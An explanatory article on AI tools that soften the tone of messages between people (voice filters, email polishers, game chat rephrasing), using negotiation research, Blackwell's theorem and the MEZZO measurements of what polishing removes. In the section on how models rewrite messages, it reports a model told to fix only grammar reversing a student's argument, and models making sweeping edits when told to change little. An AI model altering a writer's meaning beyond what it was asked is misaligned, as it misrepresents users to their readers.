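# AI intermediaries that alter the tone of messages between people

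## How AI systems come between a sender and a reader

AI systems now alter many of the messages that people send one another. A writing assistant rewrites an email before it is sent, software on a phone line makes a shouting caller sound calm, and a game platform replaces a swear word before the other players see it. An AI intermediary is an AI system that changes, filters, summarises or withholds a message between one person and another. Much of what it changes is tone, which is how a sender puts something, in wording or in voice, as distinct from what the sender asserts or asks. Listeners use tone to judge whether a person is angry, frightened or in a hurry, and a tone signal is anything they can correctly infer this way. An intermediary may remove abuse that nobody needed to hear, but it may also remove the only sign that a customer is about to leave.

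SoftBank (2026), the Japanese telecoms company, sells call centres a voice filter, SoftVoice, that adjusts the pitch and intensity of an aggressive voice so that the operator hears a calmer one. In an early description, the news site Nearshore Americas said the software lowers high-pitched female voices and raises male ones. The filter doesn't change the words. If a customer who has been billed twice shouts, "This is the third time I've called," the operator can't hear how angry the customer is, but can still guess from the words that they are frustrated.

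*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) compares messages that people wrote for workplace scenarios with rewrites by large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. One person's email lists "poor work ethic" under the heading "Core Issues". The rewrite by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, opens with "I hope this email finds you well" and acknowledges the effort and time the recipient has put in. It scores 3.5 points higher for empathy and 4.2 higher for formality on the paper's scales. The greeting changes only the tone, but it is harder to say that of the whole rewrite, because crediting the recipient with effort is a factual claim that seems to conflict with "poor work ethic".

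### What counts as AI-mediated communication

Researchers usually start from *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020), which defines the term as communication between people in which a computer program acts "on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to reach some goal. This excludes talking to Siri, because only one person is involved. It also excludes the algorithms that rank a Facebook feed or filter email, because Hancock and colleagues thought a definition that included every such algorithm would be too broad to guide research.

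The phrase "on behalf of a communicator" fits the polished email better than the phone call, because SoftVoice acts for the operator, or perhaps the operator's employer, rather than for the caller. Hancock and colleagues did foresee tools on the receiver's side, but those tools would identify social cues in speech or detect emotion and lies, which is nearly the opposite of what SoftVoice does. A game platform that rewrites chat to fit its own rules acts for neither of the people talking. The broader term "AI intermediary" covers these cases, as well as filters that hide a message altogether.

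Fu, Foell and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Self*, draw on earlier communication scholars' idea that every message has a content level and a relationship level. On the phone, the two are fairly easy to separate, because a filter can change the sound and leave the words alone. In writing, the same words often convey both content and tone. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to polish real online comments. It changed "Some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". This removed the insult, presumably as intended, but it also removed part of the content, the writer's claim about who causes these incidents.

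### Sender, channel and receiver

An intermediary can sit in any of three places. The most familiar is the sender's side, where a writing assistant works on a message before it is sent. Gmail's Help Me Write drafts emails or polishes ones the user has written. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* (2026) announced that the feature was available to everyone at no cost, although the company's help page, *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*, limits it to the United States for free personal accounts. Apple builds its equivalent into the operating system. *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* describes buttons that rewrite selected text as Friendly, Professional or Concise in most places where a person can type.

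Small changes by such a tool can alter the emotion a reader sees. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) ran Apple's rewriter on sentences that its dataset labels as angry. "I am feeling grouchy" became "I'm feeling a bit grumpy today", which loses very little. In another sentence, the writer felt "kind of appalled" by someone's behaviour, but in the rewrite they found it "rather disheartening". That replaces anger with sadness, and a friend would answer the two differently.

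Other intermediaries, such as SoftVoice, sit in the channel between the two people and belong to whoever runs it. The game platform Roblox has rephrased text chat messages in real time since March 2026, starting with profanity. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) gives the example of "Hurry tf up!", which might reach the other players as "Hurry up!". Previously, the filter would have replaced the offending text with hash signs, so a player trying to warn a friend about a monster could end up conveying nothing. Rephrasing preserves more information than the hash signs did, though slightly less than the original message contained.

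The third place AI systems intervene is on the receiver's side. When a user opens an email thread with dozens of replies, Gmail now generates a summary. A newer feature, AI Inbox, picks out what looks urgent, partly by inferring from a user's mail which correspondents matter most. Neither feature is designed to change tone, but a summary that reports a colleague's objection may well leave out that the colleague sounded furious. Some receiver-side products do target tone, such as BestInterest, an app for separated parents that softens hostile texts from the other parent. One reviewer on its store page started using it after an ex-partner refused to join any app.

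### Four questions that distinguish the cases

To judge whether an intermediary does harm, it helps to ask who chose the alteration, who knows about it, whether the original message is kept, and who acts on the altered version. The intermediary's position between sender and reader is not enough to show this.

| Product | Who chose it | Who knows | Does the original survive? | Who acts on the result |
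|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Writing Tools | The sender | The sender | The sender can revert to it while editing; the reader never gets it | Whoever receives the message |
| SoftVoice | The company running the call centre | The company; callers only if it tells them | The words do; the operator does not hear the original voice | The operator, during the call |
| Roblox chat rephrasing | The platform | Everyone in the chat | The sender sees what broke the rules; other players get the new version | Other players, and Roblox when it penalises repeat offenders |
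| Gmail thread summaries | Google, by default | The receiver | Yes, in the thread | The receiver |

Whether a message is softened before or after it is sent matters because a calm message can be evidence about its sender. OurFamilyWizard (2025), which also makes software for separated parents, offers ToneMeter AI, which suggests gentler wording and leaves the parent to decide what to send. BestInterest softens messages for the recipient, without the writer's agreement. The two tools could produce the same mild sentence, but only the ToneMeter AI version shows that the other parent was willing to send something mild, which is worth knowing in a custody dispute.

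Readers who know that a message was altered can allow for the change. Roblox notifies the whole chat when it rephrases something. Email assistants mostly don't tell the recipient, and Hancock and colleagues observed in 2020 that senders commonly do not reveal AI involvement and receivers presumably assume that the sender wrote every word. One participant in the study by Fu and colleagues used an AI tool to word a message to their mother more kindly than their usual "passive-aggressive" style. This may have helped the relationship, but it also meant the mother had no way of seeing that her child was annoyed.

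Readers can check what an AI system changed only if they can still see the original message. A Gmail user who doubts a summary can scroll down and read the thread, but the recipient of a polished email has no original to consult. People other than the first recipient may also act on a message. OurFamilyWizard mentions parents who write with legal or safety records in mind, so later readers may include a lawyer or a judge. Softening "Hurry up!" does a Roblox team very little harm, but softening a message that someone later reads as evidence of threatening behaviour could do a great deal.

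### How common the practice is

Over a billion people use LLMs each week, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), and help with writing is among the main things they ask for. Writing made up 40% of work-related ChatGPT messages in June 2025, according to Gizmodo's report on a 2025 OpenAI study. United Nations University, citing the same study, says two-thirds of writing requests are to modify, edit or translate the user's own text. If that proportion holds for work messages, about a quarter of them are requests to rework text the user has already written. In 2026 OpenAI still listed writing among the top three uses, along with practical guidance and information-seeking.

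None of this shows what share of ordinary email a model has touched. Gmail's 3 billion users show only how many people the tools could reach. Estimates from finished text come a little closer. Chen and Chen collect several, including findings that about 18% of consumer complaints to a US financial regulator and 24% of corporate press releases showed signs of LLM help by late 2024. The figure was about 38% for posts on the blogging site Medium and the question-answering site Quora, but under 3% for Reddit. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an analysis finding that LLMs had generated or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. These estimates depend on text looking machine-written, so they probably miss light polishing, which matters most here.

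Personal agents go further because they act through a user's own accounts and can send email with little supervision. Hancock and colleagues treated autonomy as one of the dimensions on which AI-mediated communication varies, and their 2020 examples of high autonomy were automated birthday wishes and scheduling. When an agent writes a message, there may be no original to preserve, because the user never wrote one.

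### How a language model rewrites a message

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes which tokens are likely to come next, given all the text so far, and picks one. When someone asks it to polish a message, the model takes in the request and the message together and generates a new text from the first word, rather than editing the original. Much of the original wording usually reappears, because the model has learned that copying is a likely continuation when the request is to keep the meaning. But the procedure does not guarantee this, and it has no separate mechanism for keeping the content fixed while the tone changes.

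How much of a message gets rewritten depends on the model and the request. Chen and Chen worded their main request as an ordinary person might, asking each model to "polish this message before I send it" and to leave the meaning alone. Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, replaced 10% of the tokens, and Llama-3.1-8B replaced 36%. When asked to make a message sound more professional, Qwen replaced 29% and Llama replaced 63%.

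An AI system can change a writer's meaning even when asked only to fix the grammar. Abdulhai and colleagues had three commercial models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model instructed to fix only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The edit reverses the student's reason, so it no longer supports the conclusion.

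The changes AI models make to tone mostly go in the same direction. When students revised their own essays, their edits were small and went in different directions. The models' edits were larger and moved the essays the same way, whichever company had built the model, and even when the models were told to make minimal changes.

Training is probably part of the explanation. Developers first train a model to predict text from a large body of human writing, both rude and polite. They then adjust it to be a helpful assistant, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare the model's answers and developers train it to give more answers like the higher-rated ones. Raters probably prefer considerate answers to curt ones, and that preference carries over when the model writes in someone else's name. Abdulhai and colleagues cite earlier work that suggests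 RLHF may contribute to the loss of diversity but does not establish that it does.

The result is warmer as well as more polite. LLM edits roughly doubled the amount of both positive and negative emotional language in the essays. Participants in Fu and colleagues' study logged 226 real messages that they had altered with AI tools. They generally liked the help, especially with formal messages, but complained that the tools exaggerated whatever tone they asked for. One wanted an email "3% more polite" and got something over the top. Another said that normal people never use the phrase "I hope this email finds you well", which GPT-4o used to open the email about poor work ethic.

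RLHF cannot be the only cause, though. Hancock and colleagues cite a 2018 finding that the short replies Google's software suggested were already too positive ("sounds great!"), years before chatbots trained on human ratings reached the public. The request to polish a message also contributes, because polishing removes what style guides call excess, such as swearing, capitals and repeated exclamation marks, which people use to show that they are angry. Chen and Chen tested whether rewording alone would have the same effect by machine-translating the messages into German and back. This replaced 21% of the tokens but left most of the hostility and rudeness legible, so their loss in polished messages seems to come from the model's standard of good writing, whether that standard comes from the raters, the request or both.

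## What tone tells a listener and when softening destroys it

Softening a message destroys information only if its tone carried some. Psychologists have studied what people infer from each other's emotions, mostly in negotiations. A theorem from statistics describes exactly what a listener loses when someone scrambles the evidence.

### Emotion as social information

People who deal with each other rarely know exactly what the other side wants or how far it will go. Van Kleef, de Dreu and Manstead (2010) argue in *An interpersonal approach to emotion in social decision making* that people work this out by reading each other's emotions. They call this the emotions as social information model. It works because each emotion tends to arise in its own kind of situation. People get angry when something blocks their goals and they blame someone else for it, so a listener can infer both the obstacle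 and the blame. Sadness points to a loss that the person feels helpless to reverse, and guilt to a wish to make amends.

Apple's rewriting tool turned "kind of appalled" into "rather disheartening". Under the model, this matters because the reader loses the sign that the writer blames someone.

Van Kleef and colleagues describe two ways an emotion affects the person who meets it. The listener may reason from it or simply react, for instance by getting angry in return. These can have opposite effects in a negotiation. An opponent's anger provokes retaliation, but concluding that the opponent has reached a limit encourages giving way. The researchers predict that reasoning matters more when the two sides compete and when the listener is motivated to think hard. A voice filter is presumably meant to reduce the reaction, but it also removes information the listener would reason from.

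Van Kleef (2004), in *Emotion in social conflict*, tested the effect of anger by having 128 students in Amsterdam sell mobile phones over a computer to a buyer that was really a program. Three times during the bargaining, the student read a note giving the buyer's next offer, supposedly without the buyer's knowledge. Some notes added an angry remark ("this offer makes me really angry"), some a happy one and some neither, but the offers were the same in all three cases. Over six rounds, the students lowered their demands by 210 points for the angry buyer, 173 for the neutral one and 122 for the happy one.

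The students who faced an angry buyer felt angrier themselves, but they didn't bargain harder. A second experiment, with 103 students, suggests this was because sellers judged that angry buyers had less room to give way than happy ones. When the buyer's offers barely moved, students gave up 240 points to an angry buyer and 73 to a happy one. When the buyer made large concessions, the buyer's mood made no significant difference. Tone mattered most when the offers left the seller in doubt, so softening probably does the most damage to messages whose content is vague.

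These experiments show that listeners use anger, but not that they are right to. The buyer's anger was invented and unrelated to how far the program would go, so a student who never saw it would have missed no true information. The wider literature also focuses on how anger affects the listener. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, combined results from 67 papers and 15,462 people. After a correction for studies that probably went unpublished, anger increased concessions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. It reduced helpful behaviour by about half a standard deviation, and people thought less of the angry person's abilities. Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg (2026), in *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone*, found that revisions prompted by such an assistant changed how willing recipients were to concede.

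The degree of anger matters too. In two negotiation studies with 396 participants, reported by Neuroscience News in *A Little Anger in Negotiations Pays*, moderate anger won larger concessions than no anger, but the benefit did not keep growing as anger intensified. A filter that turns fury into mild irritation could therefore make a caller more persuasive.

Medical calls provide better evidence that emotion can be accurate. In *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage*, Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2020) studied 11,338 callers to a medical helpline in Copenhagen, who rated their worry from 1 to 5 while they waited. Within 48 hours, 11.3% of the most worried callers were admitted to hospital, compared with about 2% of the least worried, a figure inferred from the reported odds. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar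 factors, the most worried still had about three times the odds of admission of the least worried.

That result shows a relationship between what callers feel and how ill they are, but it comes from numbers typed into a phone, not from tone of voice, and about two-thirds of callers declined to take part. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* reports a similar result for 2,857 calls about children, in which high worry was associated with about 3.3 times the odds of a hospital stay.

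### Costly signals, cheap talk and complaints

Anyone can sound angry, so a listener also has to ask why an angry tone should be believable. In a 1973 model of the job market, the economist Michael Spence showed that a university degree can persuade employers even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that earning it takes able people less effort than others. Such a costly signal is believable because it would not be worth sending if it were false. Economists call a message cheap talk if it takes no effort or money to send and commits the speaker to nothing. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still inform a listener, but less so as the speaker's and listener's interests diverge. A customer who wants a billing error fixed has little reason to mislead the company about it, while one who is bargaining for compensation has a strong reason to exaggerate.

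Expressing anger can harm the person who expresses it. Wang, Northcraft and Van Kleef found in *Beyond negotiated outcomes* that people made open concessions to angry opponents but also covertly sabotaged them. Jang and Bottom (2022) found in *Tactical anger in negotiation* that expressing anger generally reduced trust and harmed how the deal was carried out. These consequences would make anger a believable sign of a serious complaint only if they deterred people with trivial complaints more than people with serious ones. That seems plausible, since a parent whose child can't breathe is unlikely to worry about seeming rude, but neither study tested it.

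AI intermediaries change both the consequences of an angry tone and the effort a courteous one takes. If software removes the shouting from a caller's voice, the operator won't resent the caller for it, but the caller won't gain anything by it either. A patient, friendly message from someone with a grievance used to take some self-control, so its reader could infer some goodwill. When a button produces the same message, that inference is weaker. The same is true when a separated parent accepts gentler wording that an app suggests.

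Tone also matters to organisations, which depend on complaints, warnings and criticism to learn that something is wrong. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit shows managers that something is wrong but often not what. They can learn from voice what to fix while there's still time, but they take it seriously largely because the people complaining might leave.

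An angry tone is a rough sign of how urgently a complaint needs an answer. A company that softens the complaints it receives can still count them all and sort them by subject, but it loses part of the evidence about which to answer first. A caller who says "This is the third time I've called" has put some of that evidence into words, but many callers won't.

### Garbling

The statistician David Blackwell gave a general account of such losses in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He used a definition by three other mathematicians, under which one source of evidence is more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker do at least as well in every decision problem. A source can be anything that varies with the true state of affairs, such as a medical test or a caller's voice.

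A garbling is a signal made by scrambling another signal, possibly at random, without looking again at the world. Blackwell proved that the original is always at least as informative as the garbling, because someone who has the original could scramble it in the same way and then act exactly as they would have with the garbling. He also proved the converse, that if one signal is at least as useful as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. He first proved this for cases with only two possible states, such as urgent and routine, and extended it to the general case in 1953.

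Garbling a signal leaves the listener's beliefs closer to what they would have been with no signal. In an example from QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, two states are equally likely. A signal that is right 80% of the time moves the listener's belief in one state from 50% to either 80% or 20%, while a garbled version that is right 60% of the time moves it only to 60% or 40%.

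Some pairs of signals can't be ranked this way. Suppose one filter preserves the difference between furious and annoyed callers but makes annoyed callers sound calm, while another preserves the difference between annoyed and calm callers but makes furious callers sound annoyed. An emergency line would prefer the first, and a shop that wants early warning of dissatisfaction would prefer the second. Fidelity, meaning how much of what a receiver could infer from the original message they can still infer from the altered one, therefore depends partly on what the receiver needs to know.

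### A worked example

Imagine a helpline on which 10% of calls are urgent. Of the urgent callers, 80% sound angry, and so do 20% of the routine ones. Out of 1,000 calls, 100 are urgent and 900 routine, so the operators hear 80 angry urgent callers and 180 angry routine ones. The probability that an angry call is urgent is

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%.

Only 20 of the 740 calm calls (2.7%) are urgent. Most angry callers have routine problems, but an angry call is more than eleven times as likely to be urgent as a calm one.

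A voice filter that made 90% of angry calls sound calm, whether or not they were urgent, would leave only 8 of the 100 urgent callers sounding angry. The other 92 would be among 974 calm-sounding calls, so 9.4% of those would be urgent. That is close to the 10% for all calls, so the operator would learn almost nothing from a calm voice. Calls that still sounded angry would be as likely to be urgent as before, but there would be very few of them.

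| Per 1,000 calls | Sound angry | Of these, urgent | Sound calm | Of these, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 260 | 80 (31%) | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| Filter calms 90% of angry calls | 26 | 8 (31%) | 974 | 92 (9.4%) |
| Filter lowers every voice equally, and operators adjust | 260 | 80 (31%) | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |

How much the filter matters depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that operators can pass calls to a nurse, and that missing an urgent call is as bad as passing on 20 routine ones. Without the filter, operators do best to pass on only the calls that sound angry. They then make 180 needless referrals and miss 20 urgent calls, which together are as bad as 580 needless referrals. With the filter, operators who know about it do best to pass on every call, which results in 900 needless referrals. Operators who don't know about it keep passing on only the calls that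 sound angry. They make 18 needless referrals and miss 92 urgent calls, which together are as bad as 1,858 needless referrals.

If missing an urgent call were no worse than making a needless referral, the best policy would be to refer nobody, with or without the filter, so the filter would do no harm. By Blackwell's theorem, the filter can never help operators who use the evidence well.

### Shift and collapse

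The last row of the table describes a different kind of filter. If it lowers every voice by ten decibels, an 80-decibel caller reaches the operator at 70, and a 65-decibel caller at 55. Operators who know this, or who have taken enough calls to notice, can lower their threshold for what counts as loud by the same amount and recover all the information in the original volume.

Chen and Chen distinguish a shift in tone, which a receiver who knows of the alteration can correct for, from a collapse. A collapse turns different states of the sender into the same message, so no receiver can recover them. A filter that calms 90% of angry calls causes a collapse, because even an operator who knows exactly how it works can't tell which calm-sounding callers had been shouting. Polished text shows both effects, and Chen and Chen found that collapse accounted for most of the loss of hostility under the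 heaviest rewriter they tested.

Even a uniform change preserves the differences between messages only if the receiver knows which messages were changed. If half the callers use a filter that lowers their voices by ten decibels, and nothing marks those calls, a voice heard at 70 decibels could belong to a caller speaking at 70 or to one speaking at 80 with the filter on. The operator can't tell which, even though the filter lowers every voice by the same amount.

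Listeners may not be able to hear the alteration. *ANGUS* (Liuni, Ardaillon and colleagues, 2020) describes software that does the opposite of softening, adding the roughness that voices take on in fear, pain or distress. It made short recordings of shouted vowels sound more negative to 21 listeners. When asked which recordings had been altered, the listeners picked 58% of the altered ones but also 57% of the genuine ones. A calming filter might be easier to detect, especially in a long conversation, but this result suggests that operators would need someone to tell the sender, the receiver or both that an AI system altered the message.

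### The case for softening

The example assumes that anger is four times as common among urgent callers as among routine ones. In practice, anger also depends on temperament, status and habit. Some people shout about everything, and others hold back because they have learned that shouting gets them labelled as difficult. If 60% of routine callers sounded angry instead of 20%, an angry call would have only a 13% chance of being urgent, against 5% for a calm one, and filtering out the anger would lose little information. Kirby, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Features of Emergency Medical System calls*, reviewed 32 studies of calls about cardiac arrest and reported that intense emotion can mark a critical case, but that a calm caller can falsely reassure the dispatcher.

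Noise alone doesn't justify softening. Blackwell's theorem holds for noisy signals too, so a listener who weighs anger correctly would give a noisy signal little weight and do no worse with it than with a garbled version of it. Softening is justified only by something the theorem leaves out, such as a listener who weighs anger badly or can't think clearly while someone is shouting.

Listeners do make such mistakes. The finding that anger reduces helpful behaviour suggests some urgent callers get worse service because they are angry. Listeners also don't treat everyone's emotion equally. In the Danish calls about children, parents with a foreign accent often rated their worry as high, and call-handlers often ignored or interrupted them. If an operator mistakes one group's ordinary way of speaking for aggression, a filter that removes the difference could lead to better decisions.

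Loud callers may also crowd out quiet ones. Suppose the nurse in the example has time for only 260 calls. Without the filter, the operators pass on all the angry calls, so the nurse reaches 80 of the 100 urgent callers but none of the 20 who sound calm. With the filter, the operators pass on the 26 calls that still sound angry and pick the other 234 at random. The nurse then reaches about 5 of the 20 calm callers but only about 25 of the other 80. The filter is fairer to quiet people, but the nurse reaches only about 30 urgent callers in all, compared with 80 without the filter and 26 if all 260 calls were picked at random.

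Softening may also help the listener concentrate. Van Kleef argued that anger aimed at a listener causes fear, which narrows attention to the threat. *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations* (2004), the journal version of the same experiments, reports that angry messages frightened participants, who then made less use of what they knew about the opponent's real feelings.

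Suppose operators judge calls only by the words, and recognise 90% of urgent calls when the caller sounds calm but 60% when the caller is shouting. They would catch 66 of the 100 urgent calls without the filter and 88 with it. If shouting reduced recognition only to 85%, the filter would help them catch fewer than four more calls, and operators who paid any attention to tone could probably do better without it.

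The main question is therefore how much shouting hinders an operator, and the evidence from emergency lines is mixed. Kirby and colleagues found that distress makes calls harder to manage. But *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state*, a study of 655 Danish cardiac-arrest calls, found that once the dispatcher had recognised the arrest, bystanders began chest compressions in 76.8% of cases with a stressed caller and 73.9% of other cases. Those dispatchers were trained, and the callers were frightened for someone else. Hours of abuse aimed at a call-centre worker could well be harder to listen through.

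Softening could also help if the listener got the lost information some other way. In the worked example, an operator who hears a calmed voice and sees a label reading "angry" has all the information the original voice would have given. But the label works only if the operator notices it. In a randomised trial on the Copenhagen helpline, Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2019) showed some call-handlers the caller's worry score (*Impact of caller's degree-of-worry on triage response*). Seeing the score made no difference to how many callers they sent for a face-to-face consultation, probably because they paid it little attention.

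### How people soften bad news

People softened messages long before software did. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described a reluctance to pass on bad news, which they called the MUM effect. In their experiment, participants learned that another person should phone home for either good or bad news. They were more willing to mention that the news was good than that it was bad.

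If messengers always passed on good news and never bad, a listener who knew this could treat silence as bad news and lose no information. But real messengers sometimes pass on bad news and sometimes forget good news, so the listener can't tell what silence means.

When researchers Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu asked pilots how they would get a colleague to change course, captains tended to give commands, while first officers, who are junior to them, tended to hint. In January 1982, an Air Florida jet began its take-off from Washington in snow. Ice had made its instruments overstate the engines' thrust. The first officer noticed the readings looked wrong and said, "That don't seem right, does it?" The captain replied that they were fine. The first officer disagreed, then added, "Ah, maybe it is." The aircraft hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people.

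The first officer's words gave the captain little sign of how worried the first officer was, because a junior pilot with a passing doubt might have used the same ones. After an earlier crash, at Portland in 1978, US accident investigators had already recommended assertiveness training for junior crew and a more participative style for captains. Training juniors to speak plainly lets captains hear how worried they are. Training captains to treat every hint as a possible emergency is more like passing all 1,000 calls to the nurse, which catches the urgent ones but leads to many needless checks.

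## What language models remove when they polish a message

When a language model polishes a message, researchers have both the original and the polished version, so they can measure how much a reader learns from each. They can't do this with the first officer's hint on the Air Florida flight, because he left no blunter version of the warning. The fullest attempt to measure the difference is MEZZO, a set of tests by Chen and Chen that uses the same idea as the helpline example, with a polishing model in place of the voice filter.

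### How MEZZO works

Chen and Chen used 33,841 English messages, most of them short, that people had labelled for earlier research. The labels cover six tone signals: strength of emotion, politeness, toxicity (roughly, how hostile or insulting a comment is), irony, empathy and distress. Two more labels, for topic and for whether a message is positive or negative, serve as controls, since polishing should change neither. The study uses the labels as a proxy for the sender's real state, although they record how human readers interpreted the original message.

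Four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters polished the messages: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. All four were asked simply to polish a message before it was sent. Three were also asked, in separate requests, to fix only the grammar, to make the message sound more professional, and to polish it while keeping the writer's exact tone, "including how angry, polite, sarcastic or distressed it sounds". Machine translation into German and back served as the comparison.

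The readers were also language models. For each signal, Chen and Chen trained a copy of RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller model, on up to 4,000 original messages to predict the human labels. They also used Qwen3-14B as a zero-shot reader, which rated each message from 0 to 100 without any training on the task.

Their main measure is retention, the share of a signal that survives polishing:

retention = r(reader's scores for the polished messages, human labels) / r(reader's scores for the originals, human labels)

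Here r is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the reader's scores put the messages in the same order as the labels and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The trained reader's toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.830 with the labels on the original comments and 0.345 after Llama had polished them, so retention was 0.345 / 0.830, or 42%. Because only the order counts, retention would be 100% for a model that made every comment milder by the same amount.

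Irony has only two labels, so Chen and Chen scored it by how often the reader rates an ironic tweet above a sincere one. Guessing would be right half the time and would still count as about 62% retention. The irony figures therefore look better than they would on the scale used for toxicity.

### How much each model removes

The table shows how much of each of four signals survived each kind of rewriting, as measured by the trained reader. A figure slightly above 100% means the reader ranked the rewritten messages a little better than the originals.

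| Model and request | Tokens changed | Toxicity kept | Politeness kept | Emotion strength kept | Distress kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, fix grammar | 3% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, polish | 10% | 94% | 97% | 98% | 101% |
| Qwen3-14B, more professional | 29% | 60% | 81% | 94% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fix grammar | 6% | 98% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, polish | 36% | 42% | 67% | 93% | 86% |
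| Llama-3.1-8B, more professional | 63% | 28% | 42% | 80% | 78% |
| Translation into German and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 93% | 98% |

The same request to "polish this message" removed 58% of the toxicity signal with Llama and 6% with the other model. Size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3-8B is as small as Llama and kept 90% of the signal. A person who clicks a polish button usually doesn't know which kind of model it uses, and the recipient is even less likely to know.

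Across fourteen combinations of model and request, retention fell roughly in a straight line as the model changed more of the text. For each additional 10% of tokens changed, retention fell by 9.7 points for toxicity, 7.8 for politeness, 2.5 for emotion strength and 2.1 for distress. It fell by less than one point for irony, empathy, sentiment and topic.

These rates are averages, and some results differ widely from them. Llama changed 36% of tokens, which at 9.7 points per 10% would lower toxicity by 35 points. It lowered toxicity by 58, probably because it rewrote hostile comments more heavily than other messages. Translation into German and back changed 21% of tokens and lowered toxicity by only 8 points, while Qwen2.5-7B changed 25% and lowered it by 24. The drop evidently depends on which words change as well as how many.

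MEZZO gives much more reason to worry about losing signs of hostility and rudeness than about losing signs of distress. Even Llama kept 86% of the distress signal and 93% of emotion strength when asked to polish, so a helpline that received polished text messages might still learn a good deal about which writers were upset. But the emotion test was fairly easy, because Chen and Chen told the reader which emotion to look for and asked only how strong it was. A rewrite that turned anger into sadness, as Apple's tool did when it changed "appalled" to "disheartening", could pass it. The distress figures also come from only 372 test messages.

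### Flattening at the hostile end

To find out which comments lose their tone, Chen and Chen compared the reader's average score for the original and polished comments at each level of labelled toxicity. When Llama rewrote the comments, the polished score rose by 0.59 for every unit rise in the original score until the comments became fairly hostile. Above that point it rose by only 0.06 per unit, so nasty and vicious comments scored almost the same after polishing.

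Polishing can be likened to an audio compressor, which turns down the loud parts of a recording and mostly leaves the quiet parts alone. After polishing, the reader scored the most toxic fifth of comments 1.88 standard deviations lower, but the least toxic fifth only 0.16 lower. Human labellers had given two comments toxicity scores of 0.17 and 0.89. The reader scored the polished versions 0.04 and 0.01 respectively, so the openly hostile comment now ranked as the milder one.

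The same pattern was weaker for politeness. Polishing made the rudest fifth of requests read as 0.70 standard deviations more polite and the politest fifth 0.22 more. It also made messages read as more distressed, by 0.61 standard deviations for calm writers and 0.27 for the most distressed writers, which narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Polishing would make hostile comments easier to spot if it removed only noise. Chen and Chen checked this by dividing the variation in the reader's toxicity scores into a part that tracked the human labels and a part that did not. Llama removed 95% of the variation that tracked the labels and 11% of the rest, which makes hostility much harder to judge.

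Polishing may be exactly right for someone who only wants to avoid insults. The topic and the positive or negative slant of the messages barely changed, so the reader would still learn what a message was about and whether the writer approved. The people who lose information are those who have to judge the sender, such as a moderator or someone wondering whether it is safe to meet the sender.

### What a reader can recover

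Part of the loss may be a shift that readers could learn to correct for. Chen and Chen tested this by training a new reader on polished comments with their original labels. Its correlation with the toxicity labels was 0.533, compared with 0.345 for the reader trained only on unpolished text and 0.830 on the original comments, so it recovered 39% of the loss. It recovered 54% for politeness but nothing for distress or emotion strength, where the loss had been smaller.

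The paper counts the unrecovered part as collapse, which is probably an upper estimate because the new reader was the same size as the old one and was trained on at most 4,000 examples. A stronger reader trained on more examples might recover more.

Chen and Chen told the zero-shot reader that an AI system had polished each message and asked it to judge what the original writer had felt. Under Llama, this raised the reader's correlation with the toxicity labels from 0.190 to 0.208, closing about 6% of the gap to its score of 0.523 on the original messages. The same notice made its distress judgments slightly worse. Translation had caused a much smaller loss, and the notice recovered 78% of it.

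A label such as "edited with AI" may make a reader more cautious, but in this test it did little to reveal which polished comments had originally been hostile. A person who knows the sender might do better than a model that sees only one message.

### The words and marks that disappear

The losses come from a few features. Llama deleted repeated punctuation from 84% of the messages that contained it, swearing from 82%, exclamation marks from 71% and intensifiers such as "really" from 65%. It removed first-person pronouns from only 5% of the messages that had them. Qwen3-14B removed swearing from 26% and exclamation marks from 8%, which fits its much smaller loss. Swearing has a rank correlation of 0.46 with labelled toxicity, so deleting it removes useful evidence that a message is toxic.

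Chen and Chen argue that the polisher is doing what the user asked when it removes these features. But one writer may type four exclamation marks out of habit and another because they are furious, and the model cannot determine the reason from a single message.

At least one model has trouble writing a curt message even when asked for one, so people's requests don't fully explain why models soften messages. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* reports that Qwen 3 30B couldn't rewrite emails to score 1 out of 7 for both empathy and formality until it was given examples written by people.

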